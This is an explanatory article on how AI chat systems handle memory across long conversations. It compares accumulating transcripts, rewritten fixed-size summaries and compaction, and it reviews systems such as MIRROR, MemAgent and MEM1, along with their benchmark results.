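# Reconstructive and trace-accumulating memory in long AI conversations

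## How a language model remembers a conversation

A language model, the program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes text as input and produces more text. It keeps no record from one reply to the next. If a chatbot uses a person's name forty messages after the person gave it, other software has put the name back into the model's input. Memory in such a system is the text that this software saves and returns. Trace-accumulating memory adds a copy of each exchange, or a note about it, and keeps the earlier ones. Reconstructive memory is a single summary of limited length, which the system replaces with a new one after every exchange. The two approaches differ in cost, in what information they lose, and in how errors build up.

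### Stateless calls and the context window

Programmers access a commercial model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. According to *Using the Messages API*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, this interface is stateless, meaning it retains nothing between requests, so the program has to send the whole conversation every time. In the guide's example, the first request contains only the greeting "Hello, Claude" and counts as 12 tokens of input. The second asks for a description of language models, but it also includes the greeting and Claude's reply, so it counts as 30. A programmer can also include an invented reply from Claude, and the model will continue from there because it receives only the text of the request.

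Providers now offer to store the conversation on their own servers. In Anthropic's version, which is in beta, the program sends only the new messages, and a stored conversation expires five minutes after the last request. OpenAI stores responses for 30 days by default but still charges for all the earlier input in a chain of responses. The model still receives the old messages as input, but they now come from the provider's servers.

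A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, on average a little shorter than an English word. A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. The transcript is the full, unedited record of the conversation. The context is all the text the model receives when it produces a reply, including the developer's standing instructions, whatever the software supplies from earlier turns, and the user's latest message. The context window is the largest context a model accepts. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists this limit as 1 million tokens for the company's recent models and 200,000 for the others, and the reply also counts towards it.

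A million tokens is the length of several long novels, and most conversations never come near it. Someone must still decide what goes into the context, for two reasons. First, documents, images and tool outputs also take up room, so a conversation reaches the limit sooner than the length of the chat suggests. A request over the limit produces an error, which the developer can avoid by dropping the oldest messages, as some chat applications do, or by compaction, which means replacing a long context with a shorter one, usually a summary. Second, a model's accuracy and recall decline as the context grows, well before the window is full. Anthropic calls this effect context rot, and it means that a well-chosen part of the context can work better than the whole.

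The software around the model, often called the harness, makes the choice. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on AI systems that carry out long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) distinguish context length from long-term memory, which people tend to confuse. Context length is a property of the model, while long-term memory is a property of the whole system and means that information from one step remains available in some form at a later one. A harness can complete a long task with a short context by summarising heavily, and a system with a very large context window has no long-term memory if every session starts without any information from earlier ones.

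### Three strategies in one conversation

Suppose a user plans a holiday in four turns. At turn 1 she says that she wants a week away in October, has 900 euros to spend and is severely allergic to peanuts. At turn 2 she asks the model to choose between Bangkok and Lisbon. The model first reasons, in text the user does not see, that the flight to Bangkok would use up most of the budget and that peanuts are common in Thai cooking. Its visible reply recommends Lisbon and mentions only the weather. At turn 3 she agrees to Lisbon and raises her budget to 1,100 euros. At turn 4 she asks where to eat on the last night, and whether Bangkok is worth another look now that she has more money. A good answer depends on the allergy, the new budget and the reasons for rejecting Bangkok.

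The simplest way to handle the hidden reasoning is to discard it after the reply. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide from the time of GPT-5.5, describes carrying messages and replies over to the next step without the reasoning tokens. At turn 4, the model would still have the allergy and the budgets in its context, because they are in the transcript, but it would no longer have the case against Bangkok. It would have to work that case out again, and might instead defend the choice of Lisbon by citing the weather, the only reason in the transcript.

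Many current models now accumulate reasoning across turns by default. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the earlier GPT-5.6 models reuse the available reasoning from all turns by default, while their predecessors used only the current turn's. Anthropic's newer models also keep earlier reasoning in the context unless the developer clears it, whereas its older models strip it out.

Accumulation has a simple rule. Let x_t stand for the new material of turn t: the user's message, the reply, and any reasoning that the system saves. Let M_t stand for the memory after turn t. Then

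M_t = M_(t-1) + g(x_t)

The plus sign means that one text goes after the other. The function g turns the new material into a trace, which is any stored record of what someone said, did or thought in an earlier turn. If g copies its input unchanged, the memory is a transcript, with the reasoning included where the system saves it. If g produces a short note about the turn for later use, the trace is a reflection. Starting from an empty memory, three turns give

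M_3 = g(x_1) + g(x_2) + g(x_3)

Each turn passes through g once, and nothing that happens later changes its trace. If g copies everything, the model at turn 4 receives the allergy in the user's own words and the reasoning about Bangkok. It receives two budgets, 900 and 1,100 euros, and has to infer from their order which one is current. It also receives the full argument about the price of the flight, even though the extra 200 euros has weakened it.

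A system's memory can grow without its context growing if it keeps its traces in an external store, outside the context, and fetches only some of them for each reply. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, describe a common design in which the store is ordinary readable text: a core summary, a list of facts and a dated log of events. The software copies a selection of this text into the context. This introduces a new way to fail, because the search can miss a relevant trace. For example, a search for "restaurants in Lisbon" may not turn up a remark about peanuts.

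The rule for a reconstructive memory is

M_t = F(M_(t-1), x_t), with the size of M_t at most S

Here F is usually a language model with instructions to update a summary, and S is the cap in tokens. *MIRROR* (Hsing, 2025) sets S at 3,000 tokens for a system that rewrites a first-person narrative about the conversation after each turn. In the holiday example, the summary after turn 3 might record a severe peanut allergy, a week in Lisbon in October, a budget of 1,100 euros, and the rejection of Bangkok because of the flight and the food. The old budget is gone, which helps here because the model has only one figure to work with.

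Writing out the rule for three turns shows where the risk lies:

M_3 = F(F(F(M_0, x_1), x_2), x_3)

F has now processed the allergy from turn 1 three times. By turn 50 it will have done so fifty times, whereas an accumulating memory processes the allergy only once, with g. If the rewrite at turn 3 keeps only the fact that Bangkok was rejected, the reasons are lost from the memory. A later F cannot look them up, because its only inputs are the last summary and the newest turn. The user would have to supply them again, or the model would have to guess.

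The two rules also affect prompt caching differently. With prompt caching, a provider reuses earlier computation when a new context begins with exactly the same text as a previous one. OpenAI charges between a tenth and a twentieth of the ordinary input price for the reused tokens on its recent models. Appending keeps this discount because the start of the context stays the same, while rewriting loses it from the first changed token onward.

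### Hsing's comparison

Hsing compares the three strategies in a table that summarizes the case for reconstructive memory. The table's examples include Reflexion, MemGPT and chain-of-thought. In Reflexion, a 2023 system, a model writes reflections on its failed attempts at a task and receives them when it tries again. MemGPT, also from 2023, moves text between the context and an external store. In chain-of-thought, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

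| Strategy | Hsing's examples | Growth | Context across turns | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the reasoning | Chain-of-thought, extended reasoning | O(1) | No | None |
| Accumulate traces | Reflexion, MemGPT | O(n) | Yes | Accumulate |
| Rewrite a summary | MIRROR | O(1) | Yes | Bounded |

In computer science, O(1) and O(n) describe how fast a quantity can grow as some number n increases, ignoring constant factors. Here the quantity is the size of the memory and n is the number of turns. O(n) means that the memory grows at most in proportion to the number of turns. If each turn leaves a trace of 300 tokens, the memory holds 3,000 tokens after 10 turns and 30,000 after 100, and it would fill a million-token window at about turn 3,300. O(1) means that the memory stays under a fixed ceiling, such as a 3,000-token cap on a summary, however long the conversation runs.

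An O(1) memory can still be large. In this example, the accumulating memory takes up fewer than 3,000 tokens for the first nine turns, and it holds every trace in full. A cap on the summary becomes useful only in longer conversations.

The table is best read as a set of claims to test. Its entries on growth follow from the definitions, at least for the pure form of each strategy, but its entries on errors would need measurements that Hsing did not make. The main experiments in *MIRROR* measure how often a model respects a user's constraints in a dialogue. They compare the system with plain models, with its own components tested separately and, for one model, with built-in extended reasoning, but not with Reflexion or MemGPT.

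In the row for discarded reasoning, "no" applies only to the reasoning itself. A chatbot that discards its reasoning normally still receives the transcript, so the information about the user's allergy remains available on later turns. The "none" in the errors column means that no mistake carries over as reasoning, but a mistake that reached the visible reply carries over like any other text.

For accumulation, O(n) describes a memory from which nothing is ever deleted, but working systems often delete entries. Huang and colleagues list summarising, selective retention, forgetting, removing duplicates and periodic pruning among the procedures that a well-built external store usually needs. The claim that errors accumulate is plausible because false notes stay in memory, but true notes stay too and sometimes expose the false ones. If a reflection wrongly put the user's budget at 9,000 euros,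 her original message would still be there to contradict it. Experiments are needed to show which effect is stronger in practice.

The word "bounded" in the last row is the most contestable entry in the table. A cap on a summary's length limits how many wrong statements it can contain, but not how much harm each one can do. Changing a single word, for example, can turn a severe allergy into a "mild" one. Whether errors stay bounded when a summary is rewritten repeatedly is also an empirical question.

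### Where the word "reconstructive" comes from

Hsing borrows the term from the psychology of human memory, particularly the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett's 1932 book *Remembering*. Bartlett had people read a Native American story, "The War of the Ghosts", and retell it on several later occasions. The versions varied a good deal, and *Autobiographical Memory Retrieval and Hippocampal Activation as a Function of Repetition* notes that they typically became shorter and more stereotyped. In other experiments, Bartlett passed a story or a drawing along a chain of people, each of whom worked from the previous person's version. *Competitive Trace Theory*, an article on the role of the hippocampus in memory, cites this work as evidence that a memory can change every time someone retrieves it. Bartlett thought that people rebuild the past from fragments, with the help of general knowledge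 and expectation. As *Defending the narrative self* recounts, Daniel Schacter and Donna Rose Addis argue that many of the changes are useful, because rebuilding a memory lets people interpret an event and update it for present needs. Hsing's case for rewriting a summary draws on the same idea. However, the closest parallel to F in Bartlett's work is the chain of people, which is less encouraging because no one after the first person saw the original.

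In AI systems, "reconstructive memory" can mean two things that are easy to confuse. *State-Dependent Memory*, an article on amnesia, points out that psychologists find construction both when a person forms a memory and when the person recalls it. In software these are separate design choices. A system can rewrite its summary at the time of storage, as F does, and lose whatever the new version omits. Or it can keep the full records and rebuild an answer from them when one is needed. In the holiday conversation, the second kind of system would store all three turns unchanged and search them for relevant passages only when asked about Bangkok. The first kind has to keep or drop the reasons against Bangkok at turn 3, before anyone has asked about them. From here on, "reconstructive memory" means rewriting at the time of storage, unless otherwise noted.

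## Rewriting a fixed-size summary every turn

In MIRROR, the function F that rewrites the memory consists of two requests to a language model, both made after the user has received a reply. Hsing divides the system into a Talker, which replies to the user, and a Thinker, which maintains the memory. The Thinker has two parts, the Inner Monologue Manager and the Cognitive Controller. In Hsing's published code, the developer specifies one model, which performs every role under different instructions.

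### One turn, step by step

The Talker answers at once, using the recent transcript, the current narrative and the user's new message. On the first turn there is no narrative, so it works like an ordinary chatbot. It has instructions to treat the narrative as being about earlier exchanges, and to address the new subject if the user changes topic.

The Inner Monologue Manager then reviews the turn that has just ended, using the transcript and its own earlier notes, and writes three more notes, which Hsing calls threads. The reasoning thread is for patterns and implications, the memory thread is for facts and preferences, and the goal thread is for what the user might want, including unstated needs. Each is one to three sentences long. The model writes all three in one call, as labelled fields in a single text, although Hsing describes them as parallel. Since language models write from beginning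 to end, the later threads can depend on the earlier ones.

Next, the Cognitive Controller merges the threads with the previous narrative into a new first-person narrative of at most 3,000 tokens. It does not receive the transcript. Its instructions ask for the most important facts so far, the likely direction of the next turn, a strategy for responding and any pitfalls to avoid, so the result is partly a summary and partly a plan. The new narrative replaces the old one completely, and the Talker uses it for the next reply. In pseudocode:

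```
transcript = []      # at most 20,000 tokens
monologue  = []      # at most 10,000 tokens
narrative  = ""      # at most 3,000 tokens

for each user message u:
    reply = Talker(transcript, narrative, u)
    show reply to the user
    transcript = trim(transcript + [u, reply])

    # in the background, while the user reads and types
    threads   = MonologueManager(transcript, monologue)
    monologue = trim(monologue + [threads])
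    narrative = CognitiveController(threads, narrative)
```

### The avalanche example

Hsing's worked example comes from CuRaTe, a set of test dialogues in which a user mentions a personal risk, talks about other things, and then proposes an activity that conflicts with the risk. In this dialogue, the user has post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) from an avalanche and, after some unrelated turns, asks about a backcountry skiing trip in the Alps.

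| Moment | Component | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the skiing question | Cognitive Controller | A narrative that mentions the user's wide curiosity and the need for care about avalanches, and expects more talk about literature |
| Skiing question | Talker | A reply, using that narrative and the transcript |
| After the reply | Goal thread | The user's well-being comes first; the question may reflect a wish to confront the trauma, a lapse in judgment or a test |
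| After the reply | Reasoning thread | The trip conflicts with the trauma |
| After the reply | Memory thread | The user has PTSD from an avalanche |
| After the threads | Cognitive Controller | A new narrative that puts safety first and plans to advise gently against the trip |
| Next message | Talker | A reply that returns to the trip and offers to discuss alternatives |

Hsing prints the second narrative in full but not the first, which is known here from references to it in the second. The Talker's sample reply begins with a mention of being "still concerned" about the trip, which suggests that the reply answers a later message rather than the skiing question.

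The Controller adds the explicit warning about skiing to the narrative only after the Talker has answered the skiing question. That answer has to rely on the transcript and the earlier narrative, which the Controller wrote before skiing came up. CuRaTe scores the reply to the final question, so it tests whether the Controller kept the avalanche in the narrative while the conversation was about something else.

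The second narrative is about 320 words, far below the 3,000-token cap, so the cap did not force the Controller to leave anything out. The narrative also presents a guess as a fact. The goal thread offered several possible explanations for the question, but the narrative lists "potentially self-destructive behavior" among its most important facts, alongside the PTSD, which the user had disclosed. The Controller will start the next turn from that list, with no transcript to check where each item came from.

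### Three memories in one system

MIRROR's memory is only partly reconstructive, because it keeps other text alongside the narrative. It stores up to 20,000 tokens of transcript and up to 10,000 tokens of monologue, the Manager's collection of earlier threads. When the monologue passes 9,000 tokens, the code trims it to 8,000, favouring recent entries. In total, the system keeps about 32,000 tokens.

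Let T_t stand for the transcript after turn t, L_t for the monologue, n_t for the three new threads and M_t for the narrative. Leaving out the trimming, the update is

n_t = I(T_t, L_(t-1))

L_t = L_(t-1) + n_t

M_t = C(M_(t-1), n_t)

where I is the Manager and C is the Controller. The second line is the rule for accumulation and the third is a rule for rewriting. The first makes MIRROR more forgiving than the simple F of the holiday example, because I receives far more than the newest turn. If the narrative loses the user's allergy, the memory thread can put it back, provided the allergy is still somewhere in the transcript or the monologue. Once both have dropped it, the narrative is the only place left.

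This affects how to read MIRROR's results on CuRaTe, where it raised the success of all seven models that Hsing tried. The dialogues are about five turns long, so the Talker would normally have had the whole conversation in its context alongside the narrative. The narrative therefore cannot have helped by preserving information that the model would otherwise have lost. Most likely, it helped by presenting the important facts prominently, with their implications already worked out. That is a real benefit, but it is different from remembering something after the transcript is gone.

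### Why Hsing built it this way

The Controller does not see the transcript, although it could use it to check its work. Hsing (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, argues that this restriction makes the Controller compress the material instead of stringing it together, because it has to decide which facts matter and settle any conflicts between the threads. Hsing also expects a short input to keep important details from getting lost among trivial ones.

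The threads limit how much of the conversation can reach the narrative. There are three, each one to three sentences long, so the Controller receives at most nine sentences of new material per turn. In the holiday conversation, the memory thread might record that the user rejected Bangkok but leave out the price of the flight. The Controller could not then include the price, even with thousands of tokens to spare. In practice, the threads may limit the narrative more than its own cap does.

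Every component also writes in the first person. Hsing's instructions cast the Talker as the system's voice, the Manager as its subconscious and the Controller as its core awareness. On each turn, the software sends the Manager a prompt to continue thinking but leaves that prompt out of the Manager's history, so the history reads as one unbroken train of thought. Hsing uses the first person partly because a shared point of view should keep the components consistent with each other. The other reason is the self-reference effect, a finding in psychology that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves.

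It is unknown whether the second reason applies to language models. Hsing did not compare first-person and third-person narratives, and a plain list of facts and plans might work just as well. The first-person voice also risks mixing what the user said with the system's opinion of it, as in "my understanding of the user has taken a concerning turn."

Running the Thinker in the background lets the system work while the user reads a reply and types the next message, so the user doesn't have to wait for it. Hsing compares the arrangement to dual-process theory, which divides human thought into a fast, automatic kind and a slow, deliberate kind. In the CuRaTe tests, the software waited for the Thinker to finish before starting the next turn. A live service could start the next turn while the Thinker was still running. The Talker would then use the latest finished narrative, so a user who typed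 quickly might get a reply based on one that was a turn out of date. In a simulation with realistic reading and typing speeds, this happened in 0.8% of turns.

### When one call fails

A single failed call could corrupt the narrative for all later turns, because the code overwrites the previous narrative with whatever the Controller returns. If the output is an error message or garbled text, the good narrative is lost and the bad one becomes part of the input for the next rewrite. In a system that only accumulates entries, a failed call would leave one bad entry among many good ones.

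The Manager still has the transcript, so its threads can reintroduce some of the lost facts. But the Controller is instructed to connect information across turns, so it may carry forward what the bad narrative contains. Checking each new narrative before it replaces the last good one would prevent the simplest version of this failure, though it would not catch a narrative that is well written but wrong.

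The rewrite needs outside evidence to deal with errors of that kind. *LLM-as-RNN* (Lu, Tamo and colleagues, 2026) adds a feedback step to a memory that a model rewrites after every prediction. The model predicts from its memory and the latest data. An evaluator then compares the prediction with the correct answer or, where there is none, gets a critique from another model. The model uses this feedback and the old memory to write the new one, with instructions to correct mistaken beliefs instead of just adding to them.

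The tasks were predicting diagnoses, weather and share prices, not conversation. Gemma 3 27B correctly predicted a patient's next main diagnosis from hospital records 64% of the time with the rewritten memory, 45% with the full history, and 50% with an accumulating list of summaries. On weather, the best score for accumulated summaries was slightly higher than the best for rewriting. Only the rewriting method used feedback on earlier errors, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of rewriting from that of learning the right answer. Chatbots rarely get such feedback unless the user notices a mistake and objects.

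### Recursive summarisation before MIRROR

The idea of summarising a summary is older than MIRROR. *Recursively Summarizing Enables Long-Term Dialogue Memory in Large Language Models* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2023) applied it to conversations that span several sessions, hours or days apart. The memory starts empty. When a session ends, a model receives the old memory and the session's transcript, and writes an updated memory of at most 20 sentences about the personalities of the user and the chatbot. During the next session, the chatbot receives this memory and the current transcript, but not the transcripts of earlier sessions.

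| | Wang and colleagues | MIRROR |
|---|---|---|
| Time of rewriting | After each session | After each turn |
| Input to the rewrite | Old memory and the full session | Old narrative and three short threads |
| Limit | 20 sentences | 3,000 tokens |
| Content | Traits, preferences and experiences | Facts, expected next topic, strategy and pitfalls |
| Memory available for a reply | Summary and current session | Narrative and up to 20,000 tokens of transcript |

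Wang and colleagues tested the method on conversations of five sessions, using a 2023 version of ChatGPT. On one data set, human raters gave its replies 1.45 out of 2 for consistency with earlier sessions, compared with 1.32 when the model had the full conversation. The conversations averaged only about 1,600 tokens by the fifth session, so here too the summary helped even though the whole conversation fitted easily into the model's context. The summary also raised the consistency score of the stronger GPT-4o from 82 to 93 out of 100, although GPT-4, rather than human raters, scored that test.

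The researchers also checked the memories in 100 conversations and found invented facts in 2.7% of the content, wrong relationships in 3.2% and missing details in 3.9%. In one example, a chatbot that liked walking to work because it saw animals on the way became, in the summary, one that walks to work to see them. In another, the name of a documentary the user had praised disappeared, leaving only a general fondness for television. Wang and colleagues consider this error rate acceptable, and for small talk it probably is. However, they checked only the memory in the last session, after a handful of rewrites, so the figures do not show whether the errors were growing.

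MIRROR changes both the purpose and the timing of the summary. The earlier method records what the speakers are like and leaves the chatbot to apply that information. MIRROR's Controller tries to apply it in advance by predicting the next question and planning a response. The plan helps if it fits what the user does next, and the Talker's instructions allow for cases where it doesn't. More frequent rewriting also brings more risk, and MIRROR rewrites the summary 20 times in a 20-turn session, compared with once in Wang and colleagues' method.

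Simple summaries of summaries are still in use. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalising a language model affects people over time, used a prompt that combines the past summary with the latest conversation. The new summary is meant to be as specific as possible, recording fond childhood memories of eating fondue, for example, rather than a liking for fondue. The prompt sets no length limit, so this recursive summary can grow from session to session instead of staying a fixed size.

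### Every turn, or only when the window fills

Most long-running systems rewrite far less often than MIRROR. They let the transcript grow and compact it when it reaches a threshold. According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), the usual threshold is 90 to 95% of the context window. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents, programs in which a model writes and tests software over many steps, and found threshold compaction in seven. Claude Code, for example, compacts when it comes within 13,000 tokens of its effective limit. Another agent, Hermes, compacts at roughly half the window and caps its summary at 12,000 tokens or 5% of the window, whichever is smaller.

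Some developers compact much earlier to avoid the decline in quality that comes with a long context. *Slipstream* (2026) cites Anthropic's advice to start at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some workloads and at 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex ones.

Compaction is recursive too. As *RECAP* (2026) describes it, each later compaction summarises the previous summary together with everything that has happened since. The difference lies in how many times an old fact goes through the process. Suppose that each turn adds a tokens, compaction starts at K tokens, and each summary takes up S tokens. After n turns, once the conversation has reached the threshold, the number of rewrites is about

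(n × a − S) / (K − S), rounded down

If each turn adds 1,000 tokens and the summary takes up 3,000, a system that rewrites only when the context reaches 100,000 tokens will do so three times in a 300-turn conversation, compared with 300 times for a system that rewrites after every turn. The first rewrite comes at turn 100, and many conversations end before that.

Waiting also lets the summariser use later turns to judge which earlier details matter. A system that compacts the holiday conversation at turn 100 has both the reasons against Bangkok and the user's later question in its input, so it can identify the reasons as important.

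However, each compaction removes much of the context at once. In *Beyond Token Savings*, Satish, Sinha and colleagues (2026) cite data from 13 million sessions with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which the median compaction removed 72.8% of the context. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) points out that compaction often compresses the most recent work too, so the agent must use time and tokens to rediscover what it had just learned. MIRROR mostly avoids this because its Talker has the latest part of the transcript alongside the narrative.

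Compaction can also come at a bad time. A token threshold doesn't depend on what the model is doing, so it can trigger compaction halfway through a calculation whose earlier steps the model still needs. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) proposes letting the model choose when to compact. Without guidance, the model scored 40.9, about the same as the 41.4 it scored with compaction at fixed intervals, so the proposal also includes a written guide to when compaction is appropriate.

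Commercial services have adopted some of MIRROR's distinctive features. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version that summarises only the older turns and keeps recent ones word for word. It can also run in the background while the conversation continues, as MIRROR's Thinker does. OpenAI also offers compaction at a threshold, but its compacted memory is encrypted and not meant for people to read. A developer who wants to know why a system forgot an allergy can look for where it disappeared from MIRROR's narrative, but can't do this with an encrypted summary.

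There is little direct evidence on which timing works better. Satish and colleagues compared many ways of shortening the context in coding tasks, running each one three times per task. When fixing real software faults, the model Qwen3.5 succeeded 53.7% of the time if old tool outputs were cleared at a threshold, and 51.3% if they were cleared after every step. Replacing the whole history with a summary at a threshold did more harm, leaving the success rate 11 percentage points below that with the full context. They did not test summarising after every step, so it is unclear whether many small rewrites would do more or less harm than a few large ones.

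## Training a model to keep its own fixed-size memory

A developer can instruct a summariser to keep the important facts, but which facts matter depends on what the user asks later, as with the price of the flight to Bangkok in the holiday conversation. An accurate, well-written summary can therefore still lack information needed for the next reply.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Geometry with Divergent Task Evidence for Efficient Long-Horizon Agent Compression*, measured this gap in the work histories of AI agents. They shortened each history in two ways, keeping the same number of original entries each time. One method chose entries that covered the overall content, while the other first kept evidence such as goals, recent errors and changes to files. On a numerical measure of meaning, both selections had an average similarity of 0.98 out of 1 to the full history. But of the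 three past entries closest to the agent's next action, the first method kept 31% and the second 69%. They did not rerun the agents, so it is unclear how often the missing entries would have caused a mistake.

Training could teach a model what to keep. *OnePred* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that there is no answer key for what a memory should contain. This makes the usual approach, showing the model examples of good output, a poor fit. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem. The model attempts a task, receives a score for the result, and becomes more likely to write the kind of text that led to high scores.

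### How a final score reaches an early memory

Suppose a model works through the same long task 16 times, writing different memories each time, and gets the final answer right in four of them. Let R_i be 1 if attempt i is correct and 0 if it is not. A common method gives each attempt the value

A_i = R_i − mean(R)

The mean here is 0.25, so the correct attempts get +0.75 and the others −0.25. Training then makes all the text in the correct attempts, including the memories, more likely, and the text in the others less likely. Memories that kept the necessary fact appear more often in correct attempts, so over thousands of tasks the model learns to write such memories, although nobody has marked any memory as good or bad.

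The method is crude because every memory in an attempt gets the same value, even the useless ones. According to *Mem-T* (2026), this is a severe problem when writing a memory takes hundreds of steps and any given step is irrelevant to most later questions. Its method traces a successful answer back to the stored entries that contributed to it and rewards the steps that wrote them. This tracing is easier in a store of separate entries than in a single summary, where each version replaces the last.

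### MemAgent

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MemAgent*, train a model to read documents far longer than its context window. The software cuts the document into chunks of up to 5,000 tokens. At each step, the context contains the question, the current memory and one chunk. The model writes a new memory of up to 1,024 tokens, which replaces the old one. After the last chunk, the model answers from the question and the final memory alone. With x_t as the chunk and q as the question, the rule is

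M_t = F(M_(t-1), x_t, q)

This is the rule for reconstructive memory with only q added. This makes the task much easier because q always specifies what to look for.

The reward is 1 if the final answer matches the correct one and 0 otherwise, and every memory in the attempt gets the resulting value. The first training stage used questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, with those articles mixed into a text of about 200 articles, or 28,000 tokens. Yu and colleagues removed questions that the untrained model could answer without reading anything. A second stage added harder material of up to 60,000 tokens. The tests ranged from 7,000 to 3.5 million tokens, and in the longest the model overwrites its memory about 700 times.

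| Accuracy (%) by document length in tokens | 7,000 | 56,000 | 448,000 | 896,000 | 3.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemAgent, 14 billion parameters | 80.5 | 83.6 | 79.7 | 75.8 | 71.1 |
| MemAgent, 7 billion parameters | 81.3 | 80.5 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.0 | 54.7 | 10.9 | 2.3 | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-14B-1M | 60.2 | 57.0 | 8.6 | 0.0 | Not tested |

The last two rows are models that read the document directly. The first accepted only 120,000 tokens of input, so it could not have seen all of the longer documents. Both are also old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models with million-token windows. MemAgent's own decline is more informative. With 128 questions at each length, the larger model answered only 12 fewer correctly on the longest documents than on the shortest. Without the training, the same procedure still beat the plain models, but its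 accuracy fell substantially as documents got longer.

Two further tests indicate that a trained model can carry an old detail through many rewrites if it is clear in advance that the detail will be needed. In one, Yu and colleagues put all the key information in the first fifth of the document. At 448,000 tokens, this information then had to survive about 70 more rewrites, yet accuracy was 3 to 4 points higher than with random placement. The other test had three tasks that required finding a number or code hidden in a long text, including a string of 36 characters. Average accuracy at 512,000 tokens was above 96%, after more than 100 rewrites.

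One of their examples shows how much the question guides the memory. The question is where in New York the director of the film *Big Stone Gap* is based. The first chunk has nothing about the film, but it mentions a Swedish songwriting team in New York, and the model saves that just in case. Two chunks later, it finds the director, Adriana Trigiani, and her neighbourhood, Greenwich Village. It adds the answer to the memory, which still includes the songwriters, and leaves it unchanged for the rest of the document.

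### MEM1

Unlike MemAgent, which reads a document in order, the model in *MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025) has to search for its information. It receives several questions at once, and these stay in the context throughout. At each turn, it writes an "internal state", which combines notes with reasoning, and then either makes one search or gives its final answers. The software adds the search results to the context. On the next turn, the model writes a new state from the old state, the search and the results, and the software then deletes all three.

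The context therefore never holds more than two states, two searches and one set of results. However, MEM1 doesn't limit the length of a state or reward shorter states, so its memory is nearly constant in practice but not guaranteed to stay so. The largest context, excluding the system prompt, grew from an average of 640 tokens with two questions to 1,040 with sixteen.

The model earns one point for each answer that exactly matches the correct one, and nothing if it gives the wrong number of answers. The training method, PPO, uses a second model to estimate how well an attempt is going as it unfolds, so different parts of the attempt can receive different credit. The training software joins all the turns into one long text. It would normally treat the model as able to see everything before each word, including deleted text, so Zhou and colleagues add a mask that hides whatever the software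 had already deleted when the model wrote that word.

MEM1 was trained on two questions at a time and tested on up to sixteen. The table gives the average number of correct answers per task.

| Questions per task | 2 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEM1, 7 billion parameters | 0.71 | 1.87 | 1.97 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, full history | 0.73 | 1.55 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full history | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MEM1's procedure without training | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.40 |

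In the abstract for the 2026 ICLR conference, Zhou and colleagues report that MEM1 performs 3.5 times as well as the 14-billion-parameter model on sixteen questions. That is correct, but MEM1 got about 12% of the answers right and the larger model about 4%, and the ratio is so large mainly because the larger model's score collapsed. MEM1 answered hardly more questions out of sixteen than out of eight. Forgetting may not be the only reason, because the limit was 20 turns with one search per turn, and many of the questions need more than one search.

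Training also taught the model to search, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from better memory. The evidence for using reinforcement learning is better. On single questions, the model trained this way gave an exact answer 41% of the time, compared with 30% for a model that learned from example runs by GPT-4o using the same procedure. The trained model also developed sensible habits, such as keeping separate notes for each question and moving to another question when one search led nowhere. In a simulated online shop, a separately trained version scored 70.9, about the same as a model with nearly twice as many parameters, and its largest context was about a third the size of that model's.

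### Context-Driven Incremental Compression

A conversation has no final question that the model can keep in view. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Driven Incremental Compression for Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation*, train a memory on dialogue itself, and every reply in the conversation provides a training signal. Their memory consists of slots, one for each thread of the conversation. A slot holds 128 vectors, lists of numbers that the model can take as input in place of words. Each turn has four steps:

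1. **Retrieve.** The system compares the user's message with every slot, slightly favouring those it has used recently. It fetches the slots that score above a threshold, or the single best match if none do.
2. **Reply.** A language model answers from the fetched slots and the message, without the transcript.
3. **Revise.** A second component, the compressor, combines the fetched slots with the new message and reply into a new slot.
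4. **Write back.** If the best match was above the threshold, the new slot replaces it. Otherwise, the system treats the turn as a change of topic and adds the new slot to the store.

In the holiday conversation, the question about Bangkok should fetch the slot for the trip, and the new version would replace the old one. A question about tax would open another slot and leave the trip's slot unchanged. Unlike MIRROR's single narrative, separate slots protect a topic from being rewritten while the user talks about something else.

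Training compares the model's predicted reply with the one a person actually gave. From the error, the software calculates how the numbers in a slot should have differed, and then how to adjust the compressor that wrote them, so it doesn't have to find the adjustments by trial and error. This method is called backpropagation through time. Following the error back through every turn would take too much computer memory, so developers usually stop after a fixed number of turns. Slots written before that cutoff then get no correction, even if the current reply depends on them. Jung and colleagues instead follow the error to the best-matching slot, however old it is, and stop after that one step.

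One measure of the results was perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the real reply. Removing this method of truncation raised perplexity from 9.4 to 12.3. A comparison with ICAE, the compressor the new system was built on, shows more clearly why training for repeated use matters. ICAE was originally trained to compress a text once. On a set of multi-session chats, its perplexity was 28 when it compressed the whole available history afresh each turn. When it repeatedly compressed its own output, its perplexity rose to 514, compared with 8.4 for the new system.

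The longest test used ten real message exchanges, each spread over about three weeks. The system handled 428 turns, and its response time stayed between 3.2 and 3.4 seconds regardless of the length of the history. When given the full transcript, the same model ran out of GPU memory between 30 and 40 turns. Giving the system its own earlier replies instead of the ones people wrote barely changed its perplexity, so its mistakes did not seem to accumulate.

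But low perplexity is weak evidence of memory. When Jung and colleagues removed the topic slots, perplexity improved slightly, even though the replies became less similar to the real ones. Direct questions about earlier turns are a better test. The system can keep a conversation going for hundreds of turns, but it answered only 10% of these questions correctly on one set and 12% on another. The same model scored 4% and 9% when given as much of the transcript as it could fit. These results all come from Llama 2, a weak model from 2023, so a stronger one might do better.

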